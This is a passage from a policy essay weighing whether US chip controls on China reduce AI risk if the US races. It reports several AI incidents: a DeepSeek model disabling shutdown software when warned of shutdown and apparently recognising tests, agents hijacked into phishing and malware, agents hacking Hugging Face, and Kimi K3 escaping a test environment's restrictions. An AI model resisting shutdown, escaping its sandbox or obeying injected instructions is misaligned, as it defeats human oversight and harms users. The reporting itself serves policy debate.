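The Chinese argument defeats the case for chip controls alone as a safety measure. In its May paper, Anthropic told the US and its allies that their task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage", meaning that they should not help China catch up. An American company could follow that advice fully and still use every month of the lead to build a stronger model. The Chinese argument does not affect the paper's arguments about military power and trade, because those don't depend on anyone slowing down.

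The Chinese reply weakens Amodei's autumn plan but doesn't refute it. Congress has never tried his law, so the reply can't show that it would fail, but the controls have so far arrived without it. The reply also weakens the case for Salib and Goldstein's bargain, which would work only if Washington gave up part of its advantage when China agreed to slow down. Recent American conduct makes that harder to expect.

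The proposals in the table are assessed separately, and one person may support several. Amodei signed the employees' letter, runs the company that published the May paper, and wrote the principles for legislation. A Chinese critic who refutes the May paper's argument has not answered the letter Amodei signed two months later, and Amodei's support for the letter does not make the paper's argument sound.

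Congress may soon change where Amodei's plan falls in the table. If it passes the chip bills in 2027 but leaves the safety principles as an outline, his plan will in practice be the same as the May paper's. If it passed a law letting an agency stop a training run, the reply's main criticism would no longer apply to his plan, at least for as long as the agency used that power.

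## Whether controls could still reduce risk if the US races

If the Chinese argument is right and American companies use their entire lead to build stronger models, chip controls give no extra time for alignment, but they might still make the world safer. Critics usually compare the racing US with the careful US that supporters of the controls hoped for. That comparison is a fair test of the supporters' hope, but judging whether the controls reduce risk requires comparing a US that races with them to a US that races without them.

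### Four cases

The US can keep or drop the chip controls, and in either case it can race or pace its AI development. In all four combinations, the danger depends partly on how close the race is, how many developers are at the frontier, and how hostile the US and China are to each other.

| Case | How close the race is | Developers at the frontier | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, US races | China four to nine months behind, American companies closer to each other | A few, all American | High |
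| No controls, US races | China closer, perhaps level | The same American companies and probably some Chinese ones | Less anger about chips, more fear of being overtaken |
| Controls, US paces | China catches up during the slowdown unless the controls tighten | American at first, perhaps Chinese later | High, though visible American restraint might lower it |
| No controls, US paces | China catches up fastest and may overtake unless it slows down too | Probably the most | Lowest if China slows down too |

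The AI race has so far taken place only with chip controls. Their clearest advantage is that fewer developers could cause a disaster than in a race without them. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the US with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to reach the frontier, so controls on China apply to most of the plausible newcomers.

If each frontier developer had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of four would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Three more developers would raise it to 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent. Rendall and colleagues also warn of a "unilateralist's curse," in which several developers disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone.

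This calculation overstates the benefit of the controls. Developers use similar methods, so they may well fail in similar ways, in which case the extra companies add less danger. Also, a Chinese company seven months behind will reach the same capability seven months later. The controls postpone its share of the risk, and remove it only if something makes late arrivals less dangerous in the meantime.

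Chip controls might still reduce some risk if the US races, because people can use the lead to repair software. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. The Chinese reply leaves out this use of the lead. But such repairs mainly protect people from hackers. They do much less about a misaligned American model, which is the risk the buying-time argument was supposed to address.

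The time for repairs may also be short. In a joint British and American test in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on cyberattack tasks, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81 percent on a hacking test where K3 had scored 33. If the two tests are comparable, which is uncertain, Moonshot took about three months to reach the level top American models had in July.

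The controls probably have less effect on how close the race feels to American companies, since their nearest rivals are American. They may also make the American frontier move faster. If Nvidia can sell every chip that TSMC makes for it, a chip that cannot go to Shanghai goes to an American data centre instead. That would put the leaders further ahead and bring dangerous AI sooner. The effect would be small if factories could easily make more chips.

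The controls also increase hostility, and in the race model a large enough increase cancels the benefit of a longer lead. But hostility has other causes. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Those models would worry him just as much if Nvidia could sell freely to China.

### Evidence and guesses

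Chinese developers would very likely have more compute without the controls, and this is the best-supported difference between the cases. Besides the complaints from DeepSeek and Tencent, Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

It is harder to say how much closer their models would be. Sheehan recalls that China's best models were far behind when its main rule on generative AI took effect in mid-2023, and that the gap seemed likely to widen, but it narrowed instead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The narrowing doesn't show that the controls failed, because the gap might have closed completely without them.

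Scott Alexander's formula is no more reliable here. It implies that reducing the American compute advantage from ten times to two would shorten the US lead by almost 14 months, about twice the present lead, so China would now be ahead with half as much compute. The formula leaves out copying, which already keeps Chinese models closer to American ones than their compute would suggest. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the gap also depends on how well American companies protect those models.

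Better evidence may come in 2027, now that Washington has restricted rented compute. If Chinese models fall further behind, the controls will be part of the reason. How large a part will be difficult to tell if Congress also punishes distillation, as the committee recommends.

Any claim about what would happen if the US slowed its AI development is a guess. Anthropic has delayed one training run by six weeks, which is little evidence of how Beijing would respond if every American company slowed down for a year.

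The biggest unknown is whether the controls affect the choice between pacing and racing. By making a deal with Beijing harder, they might help to keep the US in a race that it would otherwise leave. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent if the US races with controls, 36 percent if it races without them, and 15 percent if it paces without them. Suppose also that it will certainly race if the controls stay. Dropping them then reduces the danger only if the chance of pacing rises above this level:

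(36 − 30) / (36 − 15) = 29 percent

These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could believe that the controls make a race safer and still want to lift them. However, a 29 percent chance of pacing if the controls were lifted seems too high under Trump, who has rejected "putting on brakes" whether or not China gets chips.

Washington might even race harder without the controls. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, compares the contest to a marathon that a runner can win only by running faster or tripping the other runner. Controls on AI models prompted his piece, but he lists chips, night-vision equipment and communications satellites as cases in which strict controls encouraged other countries to develop alternatives. He concludes that the US should run faster. A government that took this advice would speed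 up its own AI development instead of trying to slow China's, which would also be a problem for someone worried about alignment.

### China's rules

A defender of the controls can also reply that China would use a lead no better than the US does. China already regulates AI much more heavily than the US. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations, which began with censorship and now also cover labels on AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses. But the rule requiring testing before release applies to models that the public uses, so a company that kept a dangerous model to itself and used it to build the next one would seem to escape it.

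Chinese regulators have also written about loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework of September 2024, which did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence, along with a principle of preventing loss of control. A newer framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

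Guidelines from May 2026 are more practical. They tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and they leave the final decision on an agent's actions to its users. Amodei has proposed putting independent monitors inside companies. China has not, but its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

On 3 November China's planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. China still has no such national law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (roughly, "China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation", 2026) notes. The agency also plans safety standards covering development to deployment, but reports of the plan give no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

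Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on what might happen in an "intelligence explosion". It warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay did not call for a slowdown, though, and some read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

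These accounts describe no requirement that Chinese developers pause training a model until their alignment work is ready. Beijing has therefore done no more than Washington on the most important test of how a country would use a lead.

Beijing may be better prepared than Washington to test for loss of control. When Chinese regulators began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022, they had only a crude understanding of the technology. They have since spent years designing tests and reviewing the results, and Sheehan thinks they now understand it much better. The agency that Amodei wants Congress to empower would need the same experience. Beijing could perhaps start sooner, but it has given no sign of having decided to test for loss of control as strictly as it tests for subversion.

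### What Chinese companies do

The harshest evidence against Chinese developers comes from a US government test, whose results CAISI published in September 2025 and Anthropic cited in May. A DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while American models answered 8 percent. CAISI judged that model the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

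Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the government had a use for them beyond safety. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss just because of who measured it. A better objection is that the tests are more than a year old.

Newer Chinese models do better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers tried to get around its safeguards, and that no publicly available attack hijacked it. But it never refused to help build working attacks on software when testers stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

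CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters Z.ai might use, but tested the American models with their companies' filters on. The comparison may therefore understate Z.ai's own safeguards, but it gives a realistic picture of the danger, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it the same way.

A Chinese group has found problems too. Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October without funding from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model was safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests. But when warned that someone was about to shut it down, it disabled the shutdown software 39 percent of the time, which fell to 2 percent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being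 tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

Fangcun's figures cannot show whether DeepSeek's models are worse than American ones, because Fangcun did not test American models alongside them. Models from both countries have behaved badly. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August.

Moonshot provides the best evidence of Chinese restraint. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3 had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

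This is a sensible precaution for an open model, because users can remove its refusals fairly easily but would have to teach it any knowledge it lacks. Moonshot still released a model that was far better at hacking than its last one, and a company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Britain's AI Security Institute had warned in July that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

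Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and delayed training its next model in November. Moonshot made a smaller sacrifice that didn't involve delaying development. This somewhat supports the counter-charge, though two companies are weak evidence for comparing two countries.

### Whether China is racing

The counter-charge is strongest if China is racing towards AGI or superintelligence and would go faster with more chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see less secrecy and control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating because they gain from it.

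Chinese companies want AI that helps build its successors. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If he is right, they may not be racing for world domination, but they would also see less reason to stop to work on alignment, because the danger that would justify stopping comes mainly from AI far more capable than people.

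A country can also race without a government plan. Liu Shengyu felt he had to join the arms race, whatever Beijing intended. So there is only weak evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, but stronger evidence that some Chinese companies are developing capabilities about as fast as they can.

### Who sets the pace

The Chinese reply is that the US sets the pace of AI development, not the country it denies chips. American models have led throughout. The House committee's finding that Chinese developers extracted capabilities from American models also supports this reply, though the committee meant it as an accusation. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models, then when the most dangerous AI arrives depends mostly on American companies. Those companies would also keep racing each other even if every Chinese laboratory closed.

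The point that China isn't setting the pace is a good answer to anyone who blames it for the current speed of AI development. It doesn't show how China would use a lead, because China may be behind for lack of chips rather than out of restraint. If so, the controls are keeping some developers away from the frontier, which is the main benefit of controls in a race.

Chinese developers can also affect American ones without being ahead of them. When David Sacks defended deregulation, he cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof that the race was very competitive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a score of 65.7 percent on one coding test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. American companies that could lose customers will notice a result like that, even if Chinese models are months behind on most other work.

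### A fault on both sides

The US has had a lead and has mostly used it to race. Because China has not had one, the counter-charge against it relies on a forecast of what it would do, based on its rules and its companies' conduct and stated ambitions. That forecast seems reasonable to me, but it is less certain than the American record.

Even if this argument is correct, it does not refute that record. Anthropic does not train its models more slowly because a DeepSeek model answers malicious requests. A Chinese critic who condemns OpenAI's ambitions while ignoring Z.ai's may be inconsistent but still right about OpenAI.

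The counter-charge that China would race too affects which policy makes sense. If China were clearly more careful than the US, a safety advocate might want to sell it chips so that it could catch up or even lead. If China would also race, selling it chips would add developers to the race without making development more careful. An advocate could then keep the controls to limit the number of developers at the frontier and give people time to repair their software. But that is a different argument from the claim that controls buy time for alignment, which the advocate would have to drop.

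If both countries race whenever they can, neither can trust the other to use a lead well, so both have reason to want limits that bind them equally. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs notes that China's record of their meeting adds little detail.
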